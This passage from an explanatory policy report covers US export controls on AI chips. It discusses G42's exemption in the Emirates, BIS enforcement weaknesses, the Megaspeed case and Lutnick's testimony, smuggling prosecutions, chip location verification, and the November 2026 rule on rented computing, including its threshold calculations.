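The exemption for chips applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the approved list. It doesn't override the restrictions on weapons uses or Entity List companies.

The rule does not limit the number of chips. It also does not require the promises about American customers that exporters must make before selling H200s to China, although BIS wrote that the new access would not compromise the building of American data centers. The Emirates reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

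G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply for a new approval. BIS did not define the phrase, which could refer to who owns the companies or where they are headquartered. By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

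Other companies can ask to join the Emirati list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which can contest ordinary licenses, have no formal say in the decision, and neither does the committee that Abby Warren would chair.

### G42's ties to China

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of the president. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also chairs the country's sovereign wealth fund. Peng Xiao is G42's chief executive. TNW reports that the company's shareholders include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala.

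G42 built its infrastructure in partnership with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and had close ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats that is highly critical of the administration. In 2023 a congressional committee urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, citing its Chinese partners and its employees who had come from government-connected firms in China, according to *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. G42 has denied any connection to the Chinese government or military.

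The most serious allegation is that G42 technology went to Huawei and that China used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. American intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, according to a Financial Times report that Middle East Eye summarizes. The technology reportedly included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The missiles reportedly have a much longer range than some American ones (FDD, 2025). The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, so outsiders can't check the evidence.

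The alleged transfer came before G42's break with Huawei. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. G42 also reportedly promised to give up its Chinese investments, but another Abu Dhabi firm, Lunate, took over its China fund. The Senate Banking Democrats suspect that this move hid the ties instead of ending them. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties to China. He said officials had done thorough due diligence.

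### Why the staff lost the argument

Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* based its account of the career staff's warnings on three former officials who knew about the staff's reports and two other people. One insider described the Emirates as the main diversion point for sensitive American technology in the Middle East. Without the staff's reports, it's hard to tell how much of their concern was about AI chips and China rather than other goods or other destinations, such as Iran.

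The administration publicly cites the military partnership as its reason. Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war with Iran began, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TNW cites.

Democrats suspect that money also played a part. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a denial of any conflicts of interest, on the grounds that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The order of events doesn't prove that the investments bought the policy, but it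 gives senators a good reason to ask why officials overruled the staff.

### How the technology could leak

A company in the Emirates would need a license to re-export chips to a Chinese buyer, even if it had bought the chips without one. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates and works with local authorities to catch illegal trade. G42 would also risk losing access to all future chips if it resold a few thousand for profit. Theft from large data centers is fairly easy to detect if someone counts the machines.

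But the July rule doesn't require regular counts. BIS also left the addresses blank in G42's entry on the approved list, so exporters can't use the list to check that a shipment is going to a real G42 site. Around the time the rule came out, BIS's chief was calling its enforcement understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

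The best-known suspected diversion of AI chips went through Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf. This is weak evidence that chips sold to the Emirates would stay there, because G42 had received few chips by August 2026 and there had been little to divert.

Renting chips would be harder to detect because the hardware stays in place. A Chinese company could train a model from Shanghai on machines in Abu Dhabi. BIS used to limit this through conditions in export licenses, but Leber and colleagues point out that those limits no longer apply when the buyer doesn't need a license. Requiring all end users to be on the approved list may not help either, since a cloud customer never receives a chip and the rule doesn't mention such customers.

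Until BIS issued its general rule on rented computing in November, the main safeguard was G42's own monitoring. Helberg told Congress in February that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its data centers to break export rules. But in April the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also said that G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", its secure setup for American chips, was already operating.

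The July rule doesn't mention either system, so G42 could stop the monitoring without breaking the rule, although BIS could respond by letting G42's exemption expire. American officials would presumably also depend on G42 for the data they used to check on it.

Knowledge is harder to control than chips. The missile allegation involves software, so a complete count of G42's chips would not have revealed the alleged transfer. An engineer who learns to train large models in Abu Dhabi could take those skills to a job in Shenzhen. A thief who copied an American model's weights from a data center on the campus would not need the chips that trained it. Leber and colleagues warn that such theft may become harder to prevent because the American government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The main safeguards against these leaks are G42's break with its Chinese partners, which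 Helberg says officials have checked, and the companies' own security.

### Are the sales worth the risk?

Supporters of the sales argue that the Emirates will build data centers with or without American chips. After the 2023 restrictions, Chinese suppliers offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR. If the Emirates bought Chinese hardware instead, Washington would have no control over who used it. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University describes the administration's approach as a gamble that the revenue and innovation from competing with Chinese firms will make up for the greater risk of leaks. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, who has an obvious interest in the matter, says the new export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026).

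One critic quoted by The Edge Singapore said the decision would worsen an "already extreme supply shortage" of chips in the United States. Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. They also expect Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for similar terms, which would create more places from which technology could leak.

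G42's removal of Huawei equipment is the best evidence that American sales can displace Chinese suppliers. But G42 removed it while it still needed American permission to get advanced chips. That supports selling chips with conditions, many of which BIS has now dropped.

BIS still has some leverage over G42 until April 2027. If American investors bought a majority of the company, its managers and records would probably come more firmly under American law, but it could still want to sell computing time to Chinese customers. G42 might also get an exemption with no end date, like the eight American companies already on the list.

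## How well are the rules enforced?

BIS can punish violators severely, but it has few people to catch them and has been slow to act even on cases it knows about. In June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026, after the case became a national scandal. Abby Warren promised "enforceable" controls, but clearer rules alone probably wouldn't be enough, because BIS already had the power to restrict Megaspeed.

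### How BIS catches violators

BIS learns about many violations from exporters that discover they have shipped something illegally and report themselves in the hope of a smaller penalty. Competitors, former employees and banks also send tips. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, since a warehouse worker who reports a smuggler risks losing their job and now has little to gain.

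Analysts also search customs data for odd patterns, such as a new trading company that suddenly orders millions of dollars' worth of servers. Exporters electronically file the buyer, value and classification of many shipments, but these filings cover only goods leaving the United States. If a factory in Taiwan puts Nvidia chips into servers and sends them straight to Malaysia, the sale may not appear in American export data, even though the chips are subject to the EAR.

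BIS can also conduct end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer before BIS grants a license, or after delivery to see whether the goods are there. The officer can count servers and compare serial numbers, but only if the host government cooperates. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can restrict companies whose government blocks a check for 60 days, and can move them to the Entity List if the obstruction continues for another 60 days.

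The penalties are heavy. A person who willfully breaks the rules can get up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal sale of servers worth $40 million could bring a civil penalty of $80 million. BIS can also bar a company from American exports altogether, which for many technology firms would be worse than a fine.

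The bureau is small for this work. It had at most about 600 employees before the recent departures, and many of them handle licenses and rules rather than investigations. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025, or about one cent for every $100 of goods the United States exported. That comparison leaves out re-exports between foreign countries, which BIS also has to monitor. The bureau had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, where many of the suspected chip diversions took place.

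### The bureau in 2026

Senator Warren criticized the bureau's management in her late-July letter to Lutnick and Kessler (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The average license application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications, 20 percent fewer than its yearly average from 2019 to 2023. Warren cited reports that some routine applications had waited indefinitely, despite the 90-day limit, and that American companies had lost business as a result.

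Slow licensing is also an enforcement problem, because companies that can't get an answer have more reason to look for a way around the rules, and staff who spend months on harmless shipments have less time for suspicious ones. The letter cites reports that Kessler stalled applications while he reviewed large numbers of documents. The Information had reported that he pressed staff to hurry H200 approvals for China. If both reports are right, the bureau delayed ordinary exports while moving quickly on some of the most sensitive ones.

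The letter also notes the Commerce Department had lost about 20 percent of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, so the loss at BIS could be larger or smaller. Senator Warren asked how many people had left the bureau since January 2025, and no answer is publicly known.

BIS had almost stopped adding companies to the Entity List. It added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023, but had added none since October 9, 2025, according to the Senate Banking Committee's letter. The letter also refers to "only four additions" in 2026, but these seem to be the four rule notices it lists BIS as having published that year, rather than four companies.

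Reuters reported in June that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The trade truce with Beijing is a likely reason, though the administration has not given that reason for each company. The pause did more damage because BIS had also suspended the Affiliates Rule, so it had to list new companies by name as smugglers set them up.

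Some former officials blame poor management. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, they described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. Former employees may have grievances and Senator Warren is a political opponent, but the licensing figures fit the complaints and don't depend on anyone's opinion of Lutnick.

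In response, the administration points to its results. In a joint statement with Commerce on November 17, the Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors under Trump had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. It also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration.

The prosecutions are substantial, but the claim about penalties is hard to believe as a comparison of totals. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that fine would be $5.4 billion, and the statement includes no cases that add up to anything close. The departments may have compared averages, or only certain kinds of cases, but they didn't explain how they made the comparison.

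### What officials knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and press reports have put its deals for Nvidia hardware at about $12 billion. American investigators want to know whether it diverted restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows American and local law.

According to the Department of Justice, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. In its statement, the department did not disclose what the inspectors found.

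Until then, the system had worked fairly well. BIS had spotted a suspicious customer, obtained help from a foreign government and sent people to the site, and Nvidia, the main supplier, had stopped selling. But Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for another 17 months. Nvidia's decision didn't bind the companies that build servers with its chips, but a listing would have warned them.

There can be good reasons to delay a public listing. It may alert suspects, who can then destroy records or move equipment, and prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to hold off. These reasons are less convincing for Megaspeed because agents had already questioned its chief executive. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that the bureau should have listed the company when the investigation began (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). That may be too early, since suspicion alone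 wouldn't meet the legal standard of "specific and articulable facts". But by June 2025, BIS had probably collected enough evidence to decide whether to list Megaspeed.

On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favored a listing "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen" (Rupar, 2026).

Bessent's account raises a question about procedure, since the Entity List committee needs only a majority to add a company. If the Treasury took part, it would have given State and Defense three of the five votes. If it didn't, they could have been tied two to two with the other departments. The committee may also never have voted, or it may have voted and Commerce didn't publish the result. The committee's records would show what happened, and senators could reasonably ask for them.

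There is also no public sign that any department appealed to the committee Abby Warren would chair.

### Nvidia's contacts with investigators

In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the BIS investigators and indicated that Under Secretary Kessler had authorized him to speak to them, according to a New York Times report that Mollman cites. A Commerce official said that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand, and that when the investigators informed him of it, he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

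Teter gave his own account to two House committees on December 2, 2026, and they released the transcript five days later. He said he had contacted BIS after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Alice Huang, because he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could help. He also said he didn't believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing.

A supplier that has received a request for records has good reason to talk to investigators. But it would be improper if Nvidia had learned about evidence or targets, or if investigators had felt that their boss favored Nvidia. Two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, asked Lutnick about both possibilities in a letter on November 19. They also asked whether BIS had suspended its own investigation when the Justice Department took over. The New York Times had reported that the Justice Department requested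 the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), which would count against the suspicion that Commerce had tried to get rid of it.

Under export controls, suppliers are supposed to check their customers, but employees may hesitate to question a customer who is close to the chief executive.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23. It had consulted senior government officials and said his return posed no national security risk, according to Moyo (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia CEO*. But after reading Teter's testimony, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic compliance systems and whether Huang had directed the company to do anything improper for Megaspeed.

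Nvidia has received subpoenas as a witness, not as the focus, in criminal cases about possible smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed are publicly known.

### Did the Entity List action do anything?

*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Commerce posted the listing on November 23, hours after Huang's return. It covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), each company needs a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion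 but did not claim that any had occurred.

Chris McGuire, the former State Department expert, wrote that the rule "has ZERO effect!" because BIS had not attached a foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in Taiwan. He said BIS had attached one for every other Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips. Without it, he argued, the listing "does not ban the shipment of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed", according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026).

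McGuire is right that the omission is strange, but "zero" is an exaggeration. The listing covers goods shipped from the United States and American-made goods anywhere. BIS's separate foreign direct product rule for advanced AI chips can still apply. McGuire also noted that BIS had imposed country-wide license requirements in Southeast Asia the week before.

The clearest gap is for chips too weak to count as advanced, according to Shilov (2026) in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. For example, a company could link many H20s together.

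McGuire suggested that either Commerce had made a drafting error in its hurry to look strong, or someone had weakened the listing on purpose. He had no evidence that it was deliberate, and an error seems more likely because the bureau had published few listings for a year. Abby Warren's office would be responsible for this kind of drafting. If the gap was a mistake, BIS could fix it with a short amendment.

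### Lutnick's testimony

Senators from both parties wanted Lutnick to explain the delay. He agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*, but then pulled out. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, threatened to compel him to appear. Lutnick agreed again on December 1, hours after Huang finished testifying privately to two House committees, as CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* reports.

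The next day the committee replaced the public hearing with a sworn, transcribed interview on December 17. The interview will be private, and the committee didn't say whether the public would see the transcript, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. It may still be difficult, because questioners can spend an hour on one email, while senators at a hearing usually get a few minutes each. But if the transcript stays secret, outsiders won't be able to compare Lutnick's account with Bessent's.

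A Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air" about the department's work on chip diversion. House Democrats are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to run and his sons now lead, influenced his decisions on chip exports. They have not published evidence of such influence.

As of December 8, the interview was still set for December 17 and Trump still supported Lutnick. A White House official told Newsweek that the president had "complete confidence" in him. Some of Lutnick's harshest critics were Republicans. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department and asked why it had acted only after the scandal about Huang became public.

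Lawmakers have suggested removing Lutnick, taking away his authority over export controls or withholding money from his department. Chris Van Hollen, who had asked Abby Warren about the Emirates, is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds Commerce and says he is prepared to use that power. Withholding money could put pressure on the department, but unless he exempted BIS, it would also leave fewer investigators to catch smugglers.

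### Other smuggling cases

Prosecutors have had more success than the Megaspeed affair might suggest. Four of the larger cases:

| Announced | What prosecutors say the defendants moved | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, California | Nvidia chips worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | Two people charged |
| November 2025, Florida | 400 A100 chips; officials stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s | Four people charged |
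| December 2025, Texas | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| March 2026, New York | About $2.5 billion worth of AI servers sold to a Southeast Asian company, many of which went on to China | Three people charged, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro |

The methods were often simple. The Florida defendants allegedly bought chips through a company that posed as a real estate business. In the Texas case, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand.

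The New York case is the most worrying for BIS because of its size and how the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors. According to the indictment, they set up thousands of dummy servers for auditors to count while the real ones were in China. Inspectors who only count servers during an end-use check could miss such a scheme, so they need to switch the machines on and check the chips inside. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

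These cases show that investigators can break up large networks, but not what share of the smuggling they stop. A rise in prosecutions could mean better enforcement or more smuggling. Charges also tend to come long after the chips have been shipped, and imprisoning the smugglers doesn't recover them.

### Chips that report their location

Chips that can verify their approximate location could help solve this problem. In May 2025 Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The bill would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported, starting 180 days after it became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with.

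One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, so no other device can answer for it, and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested. The method is good at confirming that a chip is where it should be, and repeated failures are a reason to inspect.

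Nvidia has objected to government-mandated controls in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit built-in "backdoors" and "kill switches" and that customers would lose trust in American technology. The concern about customers is real, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features in the H20, and requiring controls by law would give Beijing another argument for buying Chinese chips. The security objection is stronger against a remote off switch than against a location check, which doesn't need to be able to disable the chip. Nvidia has since developed software that can help data centers track their own chips, but it is optional, and a smuggler would not choose to install it.

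Location checks have other limits. They don't work on a chip that stays offline, although BIS could treat a long time offline as suspicious. They also can't detect a customer in China renting a chip that is lawfully in Malaysia. And they help only if someone acts on the warnings. BIS had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, so an alert from its chips might only have confirmed what officials already believed.

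Like the other chip bills, the Chip Security Act will expire in early January 2027 if it hasn't become law by then. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

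## What did the November 2026 rule on rented computing change?

Since November 19, 2026, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a foreign data center has needed an export license if they know the center will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Before that, a Chinese company could legally train models on chips it couldn't buy if someone else owned them and kept them in another country. The new limit is about 333 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Data centers already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so it's too early to say how many Chinese customers will lose access.

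### Why renting was legal

A company can train a model on rented chips. An engineer in Hangzhou can send code and training data to a data center in Malaysia, train the model there for two months, and download the finished weights. Customs officers have nothing to inspect because the chips never leave Malaysia.

BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that the EAR did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. It similarly held that a company could let foreigners use software on its American server, provided they couldn't download the software or receive controlled technology.

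That was a reasonable position in 2009. A customer who rented computing time received only the results of a calculation, and requiring a license for every foreign login would have crippled an ordinary business. But AI made computing power itself one of the main things American officials wanted to keep from China, and the old opinion still let Chinese companies rent as much as they could afford.

It also weakened the controls on sales. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy a Blackwell server, but could rent the same server from another company without one. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that American officials suspect Megaspeed's business involved this kind of renting.

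BIS had closed a small part of the gap in January 2026. Under the H200 policy in the Federal Register (2026), a buyer in China had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. But that condition applied only to chips sold under licenses issued under that policy, and the Chinese companies that wanted Blackwell chips were looking for them abroad.

### Which data centers the rule covers

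Press reports disagreed about which data centers the rule covers. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that it restricts shipments to data centers in countries under American arms embargoes. Stan (2026) wrote in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that it applies to "any data centre, anywhere" that serves companies from those countries.

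Stan is right. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for chips going to any data center, "wherever located", that will provide a significant volume of computing power to customers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A data center in Norway is covered if it has a large enough Chinese customer. Johnson's version would have changed very little, because advanced chips bound for China already needed a license.

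"Wherever located" probably doesn't include the United States, though. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and installing a chip in Virginia is none of these. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". A Chinese company could apparently still rent from a data center in the United States, where American investigators can at least find out more easily what it is doing.

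BIS put the control on the chips rather than declaring that renting is an export. A seller needs a license if it knows when it ships the chips that the data center will rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by declining to ask.

If the data center takes on the Chinese customer later, BIS treats the new use of the chips as a transfer, even though they stay in the same rack, and the owner or operator then needs the license. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the operator was part of the original sale. It also applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made system that would otherwise have too little American content to fall under the EAR.

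The rule also covers indirect access. A Malaysian operator that rents to a Singapore reseller needs a license if it knows the reseller's customer is Chinese. Data centers, foundries and chip exporters must all carry out "robust due diligence", which includes looking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. They have to investigate more than the license requirement covers. For example, an operator is supposed to look for even a small Chinese shareholding in a customer, although that wouldn't make the customer's headquarters Chinese.

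A license is not necessarily hard to get, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary faced a presumption of denial if it tried to buy Blackwell chips, so renting them may still be easier than owning them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as bringing the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, but a gap remains in how the two treat license applications. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

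### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. To apply it, an operator multiplies the TPP of each chip by the number of chips its Chinese customers can use:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3 B200 chips

A customer can therefore use 333 B200s without triggering the license requirement, but not 334. For servers with eight chips each, the limits are:

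| Chip | TPP per chip | TPP per server | Most servers without a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 126,656 | 94 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 167,344 | 71 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 288,000 | 41 |

The new threshold amounts to a small part of a large AI data center, which can hold tens of thousands of chips. It is also about one sixty-sixth of the AI Diffusion Rule's quota for most countries. That quota was a TPP of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

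Suppose a Malaysian company has 200 B200 servers in Johor, and an AI company from Hangzhou wants to rent 60 of them. The rented servers have a combined TPP of 60 × 288,000 = 17,280,000, so the Malaysian company needs a license from BIS before it can rent them out. If the customer rents only 40 servers, the total is 11,520,000 and the Malaysian company doesn't need a license.

The operator might try to rent out 30 servers in Johor and another 20 at its second site in Kuala Lumpur. Each group would be under the threshold, but together they come to 14,400,000. The rule counts "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the two sites work that way, the operator needs a license.

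It's less clear what happens if two unrelated Chinese companies rent 30 servers each. The rule's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If the threshold applies to each entity, neither customer crosses it, but if it applies to companies combined, they cross it together. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how BIS adds up the computing power. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator would count the customers together.

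Whether the operator needs a license can also depend on what the computing is for. If the Hangzhou company is an online retailer that uses the 60 servers to choose which products to show shoppers, the operator doesn't need one. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" because it thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers a lot of ordinary business, but the operator still has to work out whether the retailer is also training a chatbot.

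One weakness is that TPP measures the speed of the chips, not how long the customer uses them. A company that rents 333 B200s for a year gets as many chip-hours as one that rents about 4,000 for a month, but only the second company's supplier needs a license. If the 333 chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform a little under 10^25 operations in a year. That is close to the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The largest models of 2026 needed far more, and a year is a long wait in this field, but a patient customer could still train a capable model without anyone needing a license.

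Customers could also spread their work over several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and slow links between sites would delay them. It would work much better for running a finished model, because each site can answer its own users' questions. The threshold will therefore probably limit training more than everyday use, although BIS says it wants to prevent both for advanced models.

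### The 90-day transition

If the Malaysian company was already renting out the 60 servers before the rule came out, it has to obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have the 90 days, but the rule's text gives that period to data centers that already serve these customers. Shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions, according to Morrison Foerster.

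An operator must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it. The average application took 62 days in 2025, and at that speed an operator would have to apply by December 17. BIS has lost staff since 2025 and the new rule will bring in more applications, so even an operator that applies promptly could miss the deadline.

BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a good argument that it had done nothing wrong. It might also cite BIS's decision in May to let data centers keep using their chips until further notice.

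### Five more countries

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

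The Malaysian operator therefore needs a license for its next 100 servers even if every customer is a Malaysian bank. An American cloud company can bring the same servers to a nearby site without a license if the exporter meets the reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly. But the exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so the American company would still need a license to rent 60 B200 servers to the Hangzhou customer.

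The security case for treating American companies differently is that their managers and assets are within reach of American courts, and they would lose far more than one contract if they broke the rules. But the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage over local competitors, which won't be popular in countries that want their own data center industries. Singapore has another reason to be annoyed. It is a close security partner of the United States, but it now faces a new license requirement four months after BIS relaxed its rules for the Emirates.

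The five governments risk penalties if they ignore the rule. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put people and companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. Import restrictions are an unusual threat in a rule about chip exports, and they could matter more to Thailand or Brazil than anything to do with data centers. The threat may persuade governments to help with inspections, but it could also make them resent American controls, and BIS needs their permission for end-use checks.

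### Chip designers and factories

BIS also tightened the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, under which chip factories must presume that an advanced chip needs a license. In April, the Federal Register (2026) described three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could be on BIS's approved list or qualify as an "authorized" designer, or an approved packaging company could handle the chip.

The November rule leaves fewer of these options to designers in places where AI chips require a license. A start-up in Singapore that isn't on the approved list will now find it harder to show a foundry that its chip is harmless. This will be a nuisance for honest start-ups, but the foundry would have trouble telling them from front companies.

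This partly addresses Senator Warren's July complaint about the gap in the foundry rule. A foundry now clearly needs a license to send an advanced AI chip to an unknown customer in Singapore. But BIS has abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so a front company could move to a country that isn't on the list. The foundry would then have to discover that the company's owner is Chinese.

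When BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule, it also deleted the export control entry for AI model weights, Morrison Foerster notes. BIS has thus limited how Chinese companies can use American chips to train their own models while removing its specific control on exports of finished American models.

### Who wrote the rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule. Agencies often consult each other on rules but hardly ever announce that someone else wrote them. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

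The statement came three days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed. BIS gave no explanation, but the Treasury may have insisted on the credit, or Commerce may have wanted the industry to complain elsewhere.

It's also unclear how literally to take it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published shortly before the announcement, cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was completing the rule. Both contacts listed in the rule work at BIS, and the foundry provisions make it doubtful that the Treasury wrote all 132 pages alone. Possibly the Treasury and the council decided what the rule should do and drafted its main provisions, and BIS staff fitted them into the regulations.

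Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, since Wiley and The Information describe the rule as long-awaited.

Abby Warren might have less control over chip rules than her job suggests. Her office would normally draft a rule like this one, the most important chip rule since January, but BIS says other parts of the government wrote it. She would still have considerable influence over the rule's effects, because her staff would carry out the case-by-case reviews.

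### Can data centers tell who their customers are?

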